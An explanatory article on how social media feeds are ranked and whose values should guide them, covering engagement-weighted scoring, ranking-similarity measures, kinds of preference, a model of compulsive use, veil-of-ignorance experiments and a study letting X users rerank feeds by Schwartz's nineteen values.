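# Whose values should a social media feed follow? Personas, participation and other ways of asking people

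## How a feed is ranked and where values enter

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, TikTok or X shows a user who opens the app. Far more posts are available than anyone will read, so software called a recommender system chooses which ones to show and in what order, a process known as feed ranking.

Early feeds showed the newest post first. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms* notes that this rule is easy to build and easy for users to understand, but that platforms moved away from it because the supply of posts grows much faster than anyone's free time. Recency then becomes a poor guide to what is worth reading, and authors who want an audience can flood the feed to stay on top. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Instagram reported that in 2016 its users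 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Nearly every large platform now ranks posts by predicted engagement instead of recency, where engagement means recorded behaviour such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time. An engagement-ranked feed is one ordered mainly by predicted or past engagement.

People often click on posts they do not think much of, which is the usual complaint about such feeds. The alternative is a value-ranked feed, which orders posts by how well they fit values that someone has stated. A value here is a lasting standard, such as accuracy or tolerance, by which a person judges many different posts. Researchers have begun to ask ordinary people which values to use, with questions about their own feeds, the feed of an imagined user, or what would be good for the public. Their answers are useful only if a platform can use them to rank posts.

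### From inventory to feed

Platforms keep many details private, but in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together the common design from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, press investigations and leaked documents.

The platform starts by gathering an inventory, the set of candidate posts for the feed. Automated moderation removes posts that break the rules. A quick, rough filter then narrows the remaining posts, which can number in the millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. On X, the candidates include posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't, according to the notes X (2026) published with its code.

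A model then estimates the chance that the user will like each candidate post, reply to it, share it and so on. It learns from past behaviour, roughly from how similar users reacted to similar posts. X's system predicts fifteen reactions, and the list in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* includes some hostile ones, such as blocking the author or reporting the post. Most of these chances are tiny. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and that the figure on TikTok is a little over 5%.

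The platform now has a handful of probabilities for each post and needs one number to sort by. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{k} w_k \, P_k(u,i)$$

Here $P_k(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ will have reaction $k$ to post $i$, and $w_k$ is the number of points the platform gives that reaction. The weight can be negative for some reactions, such as a click on "see fewer posts like this". Platforms also add terms that don't depend on the user's predicted reactions. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces an illustrative formula from Thorburn and colleagues that gives 1 point for a like, 3 for a comment and 10 for a share, then subtracts 10 times the probability that the post is clickbait.

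Finally, the platform sorts the posts by score and applies some rules to the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore view, for example, penalises successive posts from the same author. Such rules can serve engagement as well as other values. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) notes that they may matter to a platform because monotony undermines engagement in the long run, even if it helps in the short run.

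Human judgement enters at every step, from writing the moderation rules to deciding which reactions are worth predicting. It is easiest to see in the weights, which companies set by hand or tune towards an overriding target such as retention, and often revise. For most of the history of ranked feeds, outsiders could only guess at these weights. Twitter was the first major platform to publish its formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X released its working weights in August 2026.

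### Four posts and two orders

In this example, an invented user has an inventory of four posts on a platform that gives 1 point for a like and 10 for a reply. The reaction rates are much higher than real ones, to keep the arithmetic readable.

| Post | Predicted like rate | Predicted reply rate | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partisan insult | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 + 0.80 = 0.85 |
| Celebrity quarrel | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 + 0.50 = 0.62 |
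| Friend's photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 |
| Fact-check | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |

The insult ranks first and the fact-check last. That order depends on a human choice as well as on the predictions. This user is six times as likely to like the friend's photo as the insult, and the photo ranks below the insult only because somebody decided that one reply should count for ten likes.

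That decision is defensible, because replies take effort and a company that wants people to talk to each other has reason to value them above idle taps. But the weight applies to furious replies as well as kind ones. If the platform cuts the weight from 10 to 1, the photo leads with 0.32, followed by the quarrel (0.17), the insult (0.13) and the fact-check (0.11). As the weight rises again, the insult overtakes the photo once a reply counts for a little over 4 likes, and the quarrel overtakes the photo at 6. The user's habits stay the same throughout. Only the platform's view of how much a reply is worth changes, and that is a value judgement even if an engineer makes it by adjusting a number in a configuration file.

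Suppose someone asks the user what the feed should favour. The user wants news of friends first, then accurate information, then gossip, and abuse last. Ranking the posts by these stated values gives the order photo, fact-check, quarrel, insult.

The platform cannot produce the stated order by resetting its two weights if both stay positive. The quarrel gets more likes and more replies than the fact-check, so any formula that rewards both reactions will rank the quarrel higher. A weight of −1 on replies reproduces the stated order exactly, but it would also push down every friendly conversation on the platform. It is more sensible to add terms for things that likes and replies do not measure, such as accuracy. Somebody then has to decide what counts as accurate and how many likes accuracy is worth.

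### Measuring the distance between two orders

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of posts is concordant if both lists put the same one ahead, and discordant if the lists disagree. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ posts,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical lists have a tau of 1, reversed lists have a tau of −1, and unrelated lists average about 0. Four posts make six pairs. The engagement order and the stated-value order agree on only one pair, with the photo ahead of the fact-check, so tau is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. This user's feed is closer to the reverse of the order they asked for than to that order.

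*Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) points out that tau requires both lists to contain exactly the same items and treats every rank as equally important. Swapping the top two posts changes tau as much as swapping the bottom two, though many users never scroll to the bottom. Rank-biased overlap avoids both problems. According to *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020), Webber and colleagues devised it for rankings in which the top matters most.

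At each depth $d$, the agreement between the two lists, $A_d$, is the number of posts that appear in the top $d$ of both, divided by $d$.

| Depth | Top of the engagement order | Top of the stated-value order | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | insult | photo | 0 |
| 2 | insult, quarrel | photo, fact-check | 0 |
| 3 | insult, quarrel, photo | photo, fact-check, quarrel | 2/3 |
| 4 | all four | all four | 1 |

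Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of these agreements, with weights that shrink at each step down:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The parameter $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and *Interplay Between Hierarchy and Centrality in Complex Networks* (2021) describes it as the probability of continuing to the next rank. A reader who looks at the first post and continues after each post with probability $p$ sees two posts on average at $p$ = 0.5 and ten at $p$ = 0.9. The result ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. In the example, the sum over the four depths is 0.15 at $p$ = 0.5.

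The formula assumes infinitely long rankings, so short lists need some care. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) explains that a sum that stops at depth 4 is a lower bound, since any overlap further down could only raise it. At $p$ = 0.9 the example scores 0.13, which looks very low, but two identical four-post lists would score only 0.34. A raw overlap figure for a short feed is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) used the measure to compare feeds assembled by young adults with an engagement-ranked feed, and drew random feeds from the same inventory as a baseline. Ties also complicate the measure, for instance when people rate posts on a coarse scale and give several the same rating. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows that the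 way a researcher handles ties can change the score substantially.

### A stand-in for what people want

The difference between the two orders matters because engagement is an imperfect record of what people want. Platforms still have a decent reason to use it as a proxy. A company may care about advertising income, contented users and perhaps some civic goals, but nobody can measure how showing a single post affects any of these. Engagement data arrive immediately for every post. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement by this role, as ordinary user behaviour that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else.

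A recommender system optimises a measurable stand-in for what people want. The stand-in only correlates with what they want, which makes feed ranking an alignment problem. In artificial intelligence research, "alignment" means getting a system to do what its designers and users intend, given that nobody can specify the right action for every case in advance. The system ignores whatever the stand-in leaves out, and people who know about the stand-in will try to score well on it. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely they were to be clicked. Clickbait thumbnails spread across the site, and the company switched to expected watch time. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure changes its meaning once people know that something important depends on it.

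Time spent is also a stand-in for satisfaction. Stray and colleagues give the example of older users who read more slowly than younger ones. A platform that judges satisfaction by reading time will overestimate how satisfied these older users are.

The engineers already know this, and Thorburn and colleagues stress that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. Naming what should replace engagement is harder. A rule against promoting false news gives no guidance on which true news to select, as Stray and colleagues argue, so somebody has to supply a positive goal.

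### Who has a stake, and how to ask them

The same four posts affect people other than the user, who is the obvious person to ask. The people who wrote the posts want an audience. The target of the insult and the quarrelling celebrities are discussed in the posts but may not use the platform. The public has an interest in whether a correction reaches as many people as the claim it corrects. The platform has to earn enough to keep running. Stray and colleagues name users, content producers, platforms and non-users as the parties to a recommender system. The people discussed and the wider public belong at least partly in the last group. These interests conflict. For example, showing the quarrel might suit the user, the post's author and the platform while harming the two people having it.

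Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to express preferences or values in a usable form. It can be as simple as a survey question about a single post. Facebook, for example, has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time. Platforms have far fewer survey answers than behavioural data, so they train models on those answers to predict what other users would have said. The answers also vary with the wording of the question, and people tend to give answers that sound respectable.

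Participatory design requires more of people, who help design the systems that affect them. In one project that Stray and colleagues cite, representatives of the groups involved helped define the ranking function that matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and local food banks. For a feed, participants can choose and order the posts themselves and explain the principles they followed.

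Some of these exercises use a persona, a short description of an imagined user for whom the participant designs or orders a feed. One of the personas in the study by Kim and colleagues is an 18-year-old "Free Thinker" who is politically undecided, curious but cautious. Someone arranging their own feed in front of an interviewer has a reason to pick posts that make them look good, and using a persona removes some of that pressure. It also shifts the question from personal taste to what a feed ought to contain, which is why Kim and colleagues describe their personas as "reflective prompts" and not as proxies for the participants. However, participants have to guess what a stranger would want, or should want, from a few lines of description and their own opinions.

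## What counts as a preference, and on whose behalf it is given

Guessing what a stranger wants from a feed requires some idea of what it means to want something. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use "preference" differently, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet produced a treatment that suits them all. The example of a single user is enough to distinguish the meanings that matter for feeds.

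Nadia, a hypothetical user, lives near a hostel for refugees. Her feed often shows her posts abusing its residents. She detests these posts and replies to every one. When a researcher asks what she would change about her feed, she says she wants fewer of them. But if one called for a crowd to gather outside the hostel on Friday, she would want to see that post.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's behavior. Nadia always replies to these posts, so the usual inference is that she wants more of them. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, and Nadia says she wants fewer. A considered preference is what she would endorse after reflection with relevant information. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, add that the person should have a richer set of options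 and enough self-control. Under those conditions, Nadia would probably choose a feed that drops the routine abuse and puts Friday's call near the top, a choice that neither "more" nor "fewer" describes.

Values are broader than any of these. Nadia values tolerance, and she can apply it to posts on subjects she has never thought about, which makes values attractive as a basis for ranking. But tolerance alone does not determine how many abusive posts she should see. It is a reason to keep them away from people who might enjoy them, and perhaps a reason to show them to someone who will answer them, so somebody still has to decide how the value should affect the order of posts.

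People also have preferences about their own preferences, which Ashton and Franklin (2022) call meta-preferences. A film someone enjoys but wishes they didn't is a guilty pleasure, and when someone dislikes a thing and is glad to dislike it, they call that a righteous hatred. Nadia's loathing of the posts is a righteous hatred. She may also enjoy the arguments more than she would like to, which would make the arguing a guilty pleasure, but the platform records a reply in either case.

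### The argument for ranking by engagement

Engagement is convenient and profitable to optimise, but there is also a respectable moral argument for it:

1. What people do shows what they want.
2. What people want shows what is good for them.
3. A recommender system's job is to serve those wants.

In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) describe something close to this as the dominant narrative in research on recommender systems. They think it is defective because the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate.

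Still, the argument for relying on what people do rather than what they say is appealing. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* gives the standard examples of people who say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger, or say they want independent bookshops and then buy online. People can say they want something without giving anything up for it, so economists tend to trust the purchase. Stafford considers this only part of the truth. Relying on behaviour also helps avoid snobbery, since nobody at the company has to decide that people ought to prefer documentaries.

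### Does behaviour show what people want?

Brown imagines a user who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The platform logs the same twelve seconds whether the user enjoyed the video and would like more, found it eye-catching but thinks such videos are a waste of time, hate-watched it, or stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking to them.

More deliberate actions are ambiguous too. According to the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP, Elon Musk, the owner of X, wrote in 2024 that its algorithm treats forwarding a post to friends as a strong sign of liking it. He added that it could not yet detect when people forwarded a post because it outraged them. Replies like Nadia's may be the worst case. 404 Media reported that, in a study of X, the posts people replied to clashed more clearly with their values than those they engaged with in other ways.

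There is also direct evidence that people do things they would rather not do. Brown cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) let participants set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. If their phone use had simply shown what they wanted, they would have had no reason to restrict it.

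A defender of engagement can fairly answer that setting a limit is also behaviour. The objection therefore applies to clicks, replies and viewing time, not to behaviour in general, and a platform could watch for more telling actions. But it would still see only choices among the options that people notice, and Nadia's screen has no button for "only if it is urgent".

Another defence, behaviourism, makes the premise true by definition. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) describe it as the view that preferences only redescribe what people do. On this view, Nadia prefers the abusive posts because she replies to them, and her feelings about them are irrelevant. Dietrich and List instead defend mentalism, which treats preferences as real phenomena that, like electrons, nobody can observe directly.

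If a preference is only a summary of a person's conduct, it is unclear why satisfying it should do the person any good. Fanciullo argues in *On Sense and Preference* that the word "preference" has two senses, one closely connected with choice and the other with welfare. The argument for engagement needs the choice sense to infer what people want from their behaviour, and the welfare sense to support the claim that satisfying those wants is good for them. This shift in meaning is easy to miss when one word is used for both.

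### Does getting what you want do you good?

Welfare here means how well a person's life goes for that person. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) distinguishes theories that define it by states of mind such as happiness, by the satisfaction of the person's own preferences, or by a list of goods such as health and friendship that count whether or not the person wants them. Only the preference theories directly support the inference that people are better off when they get what they want. The version the paper defends counts only informed preferences, which excludes a click on a misleading headline.

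People also want things for reasons unconnected with their own welfare. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes a passage in which the economist distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If the thought of other people's suffering makes someone feel ill, their concern is sympathy, and helping may make them feel better. If it doesn't affect how they feel, but they think the suffering is wrong and are ready to act against it, their concern is commitment. Nadia may reply to abuse out of commitment, in which case she is doing what she wants to do even though it may make her evenings worse.

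### How use can rise while welfare falls

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the self-control problem mathematically. It starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Like a well-meaning host, the platform in the model aims only to make users better off, but it can observe only their behaviour, so any harm it does comes from misreading them rather than from greed.

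The user in the model has two parts. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the post on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. The user reads posts one at a time, and four quantities determine how the visit goes:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of a post to system 2 while it is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time it takes to read a post.
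- $q$ is the probability, after each post, that system 2 still wants more.
- $p$ is the probability that a post appeals to system 1, which then moves on to the next post without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

At first system 2 is interested. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ posts on average, and each post brings a net benefit of $\bar v - W$. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when a post fails to hook system 1. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ posts on average. The user gets nothing from them and loses $W$ each time. Adding the two phases gives the expected length of a visit, $T$, and the expected benefit, $S$:

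$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Moreishness makes the visit longer and less beneficial. System 2 can foresee this, so if $S$ would be negative, the user stays away and $T$ drops to zero.

The table applies the formulas to some invented feeds, with $\bar v$ = 2 and $W$ = 1.

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Posts per visit | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
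| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Posts that hold real interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Moreish posts | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Very moreish posts | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Even more moreish posts | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the changes raise use from 5 posts to 8. One makes the user better off and the other much worse off, but a platform that measures only the length of visits cannot tell which has happened. If the platform keeps making posts more moreish, use rises until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the most use leaves the user no better off than if they had stayed away.

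A gripping post may also be worth reading. Suppose each increase in $p$ raises $\bar v$ by the same amount, starting from the first feed in the table. The user's benefit now rises to about 6.5 when $p$ is 0.55 and visits last about 6 posts. As visits get longer, the benefit falls, reaching zero at between 14 and 15 posts. Raising $p$ helps the user at first, but the platform cannot tell from the length of visits when to stop.

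People can also spend more time on a feed than is good for them without acting on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching when a short one would have solved their problem.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. A platform therefore needs to find out whether its content meets these conditions. Surveys can show whether satisfaction rises or falls with use. The platform can also track how many people come back, since long visits by a shrinking group of users suggest that the posts are moreish. Reminders to take a break are another test, because a user who is merely hooked will often leave at that point and an interested one will carry on.

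This shows that use and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. The model also assumes that the reflective part of the user is the real one, which is contested, and that users can judge in advance how a visit will turn out. People who are too optimistic about that could keep coming back even though their visits leave them worse off, which would make the problem more serious than the model suggests.

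### Is it the system's job to serve those wants?

We can understand the feed's role in at least two ways. If it is a servant, it should do what the user asks, and Nadia has asked for fewer abusive posts. If it is more like a guardian, it should do what is good for her, and her replies are poor evidence of that. Neither role directly justifies ranking by engagement, but engagement is still useful evidence in both, especially when people have no strong feelings about a post or asking them would bother them.

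Both versions also leave out everyone but the reader. A feed full of lies about the hostel could serve Nadia's neighbours very well by their own standards. The hostel's residents may never open the app, and it is hard to see how an argument about what is good for the reader could take their interests into account.

### The trouble with asking

If behaviour is such a poor guide, the obvious alternative is to ask people. But stated preferences have problems of their own.

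People tend to give respectable answers when asked what they want, though personas can weaken this tendency. Someone who tells an interviewer that they want more foreign news may not be happy with a feed full of it. Their answer still has some value because it shows which standards they recognise.

A more basic worry is that there may be no preference to report until someone asks. Brown mentions the psychologist Paul Slovic's finding that people construct some preferences while they are being questioned. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) make a similar point about feeds in *Compass*, where they write that what people want can be ambiguous, with competing goals they have not yet worked out. But people also form their habits in response to what a platform shows them, so a preference formed during a careful interview may be more the person's own than one formed during an hour of scrolling.

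People can also state an ideal without giving anything up for it. A survey that asks whether people want accurate news, for example, does not make them give up any gossip. Better questions include a trade-off, such as having people choose ten posts out of a hundred. The screen-time experiment answers this objection well, because its participants did give something up for their ideal on evenings when they could not easily get past the limit.

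People also change their minds, and what they want varies with their mood. Somebody who wants serious reporting at breakfast may want videos of dogs by the evening, and neither preference is a mistake. Barua and colleagues built a browser extension that prompts people, while they watch YouTube's short videos, to say what they want more or less of. In a ten-day study with 15 people, users of the extension refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in a group whose members had to take the initiative themselves. A single questionnaire would have missed nearly all of those revisions. However, the prompts may have created some of the preferences they recorded, rather than revealing what people already wanted.

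Considered preferences avoid many of these problems in principle, but nobody can observe them. Someone has to guess what Nadia would want if she were calmer and better informed, and that guess can justify almost any interference. Stray and colleagues raise the difficult case of a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder, when research indicates that dieting videos harm such people. Is the platform allowed, or even obliged, to hold back videos that the user has asked to see? People who would support holding them back might still object to a platform that hides political posts for the reader's own good.

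One safeguard against paternalism is a recommender that keeps a description of the user's preferences which the user can inspect and correct, as Lazar and colleagues propose. This works well for a user like Nadia, but less well for the person with the eating disorder, who might overrule the platform where its guess was right.

### On whose behalf?

So far the question has been what Nadia wants for herself. An interviewer could also ask her what her nephew's feed should contain, or what feeds in general should do. The standpoint of an answer is the person or group on whose behalf someone gives it. Nadia might give the following answers without contradicting herself.

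| Standpoint | Question | Nadia's answer | Her reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herself | What do you want to see? | Hardly any abuse, unless it is urgent | She wants quieter evenings but needs to know about threats |
| A particular other | What should your 15-year-old nephew see? | No abuse at all | He is young, and she feels responsible for him |
| Someone she might turn out to be | What rule would you pick if you might be anyone in town, including a hostel resident? | Abuse of residents should not reach a large audience | She might be its target |
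| Everyone | What should feeds in the town do? | Carry accurate arguments for and against the hostel | The town has to decide its future |

Nadia is tired of arguments about the hostel and would happily never read another, but as a citizen she wants her neighbours to read several. The question about her nephew is also ambiguous, because she could predict what he would choose or decide what he ought to have.

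Sen complained in 1977 that economists gave each person a single preference ranking and expected it to represent the person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. Anyone with no use for these distinctions, he wrote, "must be a bit of a fool" (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). The economist John Harsanyi had already described people as having two rankings, one for their subjective preferences and one for their ethical ones. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments*, Sen thought this was an advance.

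The distinction affects how to interpret any gap between what people click and what they say they want. The usual explanation is that people say they want less outrage but lack the willpower to resist it. But a person may also click as a bored individual and answer the survey as a citizen. Both answers are then sincere responses to different questions, and more self-control would not close the gap. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if they specify the standpoint when they ask. A platform that looks only at engagement can't tell them apart, so it will treat Nadia's replies as a sign of what she likes to read, although she may be writing them for the sake of everyone else in the thread.

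### Choosing without knowing your place

The question about someone she might turn out to be comes from the philosopher John Rawls. He imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what their position in it would be. Their choice would be fair because they could not favour themselves. Rawls predicted that they would protect whoever ended up worst off, while Harsanyi predicted that they would choose whatever produced the most benefit overall. Rawls also thought that people would stand by their choice once the veil lifted.

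Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested these ideas in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus. Some fields had many trees and others had few. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping the players in the richest fields, or help the players who were worst off at the start. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people.

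In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. That study was small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 to 37.6. The two largest studies found smaller odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. One of those two studies replaced the written description of the harvest with a game in which participants steered a figure around a field.

After the round, the researchers randomly gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose now. The revealing answers came from people whose earlier choice would now cost them money. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst off from behind the veil kept that choice, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing their position. Only 29% of those who had chosen the largest harvest from behind the veil kept theirs. By this test, helping the worst off looks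 more like a considered preference than maximising the total does, though the test is mild because the second round was hypothetical.

People's choices behind the veil seem to have had more to do with fairness than with insuring themselves against a bad field. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining themselves accounted for 51% of the variation in those choices, while their attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% and their politics less still. That comparison somewhat overstates the role of fairness, since people gave their explanations after choosing and some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. A further study also complicates the fairness explanation, because the veil still pushed participants towards helping the worst off when Weidinger and colleagues told them that the other players were bots, which left nobody to be fair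 to.

In the last study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the results. The veil no longer had a detectable effect on the choice. The wording of the principles therefore seems to have contributed to the veil's earlier effect, which matters for anyone eliciting values for a feed.

Participants in these experiments chose between two principles rather than ranking posts, and they could see from a chart who was worst off. The worst-off person is much harder to identify in a feed. It might be the target of a pile-on, a writer whose posts nobody sees, or a reader who believes in a false cure. A veil would stop Nadia from favouring herself, but she would still have to compare those harms.

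### Each user alone, or the public?

One argument for letting each user decide is that users know their own lives. Nadia knows better than any committee what her evenings are like. Another is that people disagree about what makes a good feed, so any single order would impose some people's values on others. A third is that giving users the choice would break up concentrated power. Lazar and colleagues object that a handful of proprietors now control the attention of billions.

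One approach is middleware, an independent ranking service that the user picks and that sits between the platform and the screen. Lazar and colleagues report that it has largely stalled because platforms will not share the behavioural data such services need, citing competition and data-protection law. They hope that large language models can avoid this problem. A personal recommender built on one could read the posts and the user's instructions directly, without needing records of what millions of other people clicked.

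Better technology may not be enough. Barua and colleagues note that only a small fraction of users ever build a custom feed on platforms that allow it. The rest get a default that someone else has to choose, and for most people that choice will matter more than the freedom to change it.

The main argument for giving the public a say is that feeds can harm third parties. If Nadia filters out the abuse, her evenings improve, but the hostel's residents are no safer, because her neighbours still see it and those who enjoy it have no reason to filter it out. Personal choices also affect other people's feeds. Platforms predict what one user will do from the behaviour of similar users, so a reply from Nadia can help to spread the post she is attacking.

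There are also some goods that no individual can secure alone. Lazar and colleagues give the example of a person who wants a public sphere that supports democratic deliberation. A single click can't express that wish, and changing one person's feed wouldn't fulfil it. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) argues that the goals of recommender systems for social good should come from participatory and democratic processes, with users, creators and other stakeholders as full co-designers rather than only subjects of user studies.

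Public control can also harm people. The hostel's residents are few, and a town that dislikes them could vote for feeds that bury their side of the story. The people who take part in such processes may not be representative of those who don't. People will also be tempted to seize control of any body with authority over what everyone reads, whether it answers to a company or to voters.

In the most plausible arrangement, the public would set limits on posts that harm other people, and perhaps the defaults too, and users would order whatever remains as they liked. Nadia could then control how much she reads about the hostel, but her neighbours would have no right to a feed that incites a crowd against it. The boundary will be hard to draw, since almost any political post affects other people if it changes how someone votes. People also disagree about where it lies, so somebody has to choose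 a rule for combining their answers.

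## Asking people what they want in their own feed

The simplest thing to ask people is what they want in their own feed. Nadia might answer that she wants more tolerance. To act on her answer, a ranking system has to be told which posts express tolerance, how strongly, and how much tolerance should count against everything else she wants. Since 2025, several research teams have built tools that supply this information and reorder real feeds. The tools differ mainly in how users answer. Some offer a fixed list of values, some accept a description in ordinary words, and one asks for reactions while the user scrolls.

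### Nineteen values in a circle

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let X users reorder their own feeds by values. They took the values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory holds that the same basic values motivate people in every culture. The current version has 19 values in four groups.

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
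| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, universal concern (equality and justice for all), preservation of nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, resources, face (reputation) | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Self-directed thoughts, self-directed actions, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, rule conformity, interpersonal conformity (not upsetting people), humility | Openness to change |

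Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, and opposite values conflict. A few sit on a border, such as humility, which is close to self-transcendence. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose this list over longer ones because of the circle. A feed has limited room at the top, so promoting one value means demoting others, and the theory predicts which values will conflict.

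### From a slider to an order

To find the values in a post, the researchers gave its text, images and link descriptions to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The model scored each of the 19 values from 0 (absent) to 6 (strongly expressed). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked these scores on 4,562 posts that at least four people had already scored. The model's scores differed from the human average by 0.95 points, while a single person's scores differed from the average of the others by 1.07 points. The human figure is a fairly easy standard to beat, since people often disagree about which values a post expresses.

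The user then gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, by moving a slider in steps of 0.25. The score of post $i$ for user $u$ is

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{v=1}^{19} w_{u,v}\,x_{i,v}$$

where $w_{u,v}$ is the user's weight for value $v$ and $x_{i,v}$ is the post's label for it. Mathematicians call this sum a dot product. It has the same form as the formula platforms use, with values in place of predicted reactions. If tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.25, a post needs four times as much personal security to rank level with a post about tradition.

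The paper illustrates this with two users. Jeanne wants self-transcendence in her feed, so she sets those values to 1 and the self-enhancement values to −1. Jeff does the reverse. Here is how their weights would order four invented posts.

| Post | Value labels | Jeanne's score | Jeff's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal for volunteers | Caring 6, universal concern 4 | 10 | −10 |
| Holiday photo | Hedonism 3 | 0 | 0 |
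| Charity founder wins an award | Caring 4, achievement 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Boast about a pay rise | Achievement 6, resources 3 | −9 | 9 |

Jeanne's feed follows the order of the table and Jeff's reverses it, so Kendall's tau between them is −1. But few people are this consistent. Suppose Jeanne also likes to hear about her colleagues' successes and raises achievement to 0.5. The award now scores 6.5 and moves up to second place. The boast scores 3 for achievement and −3 for resources, so it ties with the photo at 0. The system breaks ties by keeping X's original order.

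A weighted sum can't express every preference. For example, Jeanne can't ask for posts about achievement only when they also express caring, which is roughly how the post about the award differs from the boast.

The scoring scale causes a less obvious problem, because a label of 0 covers both posts that have nothing to do with a value and posts that attack it. If Nadia sets tolerance to 1 and leaves the other sliders alone, posts that express tolerance rise to the top, but an abusive post about the hostel scores the same as a picture of somebody's lunch. X's order breaks the tie, and it probably favours the abusive post because she always replies to abuse. She can't turn abuse down directly because none of the 19 values stands for it, though a lower weight on dominance might catch some of it.

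### Can people recognise the feed they asked for?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether any of this makes a visible difference. The first included 141 X users in the United States from across the political spectrum. They filled in the Portrait Value Questionnaire, a 57-item survey that measures how important each of Schwartz's values is to a person. A browser extension collected posts from their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm fills and orders.

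In each of four rounds, the researchers gave one of the participant's most important values a weight of 1 and all the others 0. They ranked about 270 posts this way and showed the top 20 next to the top 20 in X's order, without saying which was which. Participants were told the value and had to pick the feed with more of it. They chose correctly in 76.1% of rounds, compared with 50% expected by chance. Fifty-two of the 141 participants got all four rounds right, compared with about nine expected by chance.

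Some values were much easier to spot than others. Participants recognised feeds ranked by caring 89.7% of the time, those ranked by self-directed actions 62.0% of the time, and those ranked by interpersonal conformity 47.1% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Caring is an easier idea to grasp, and X's feed may already contain plenty of self-direction, which would leave less of a contrast.

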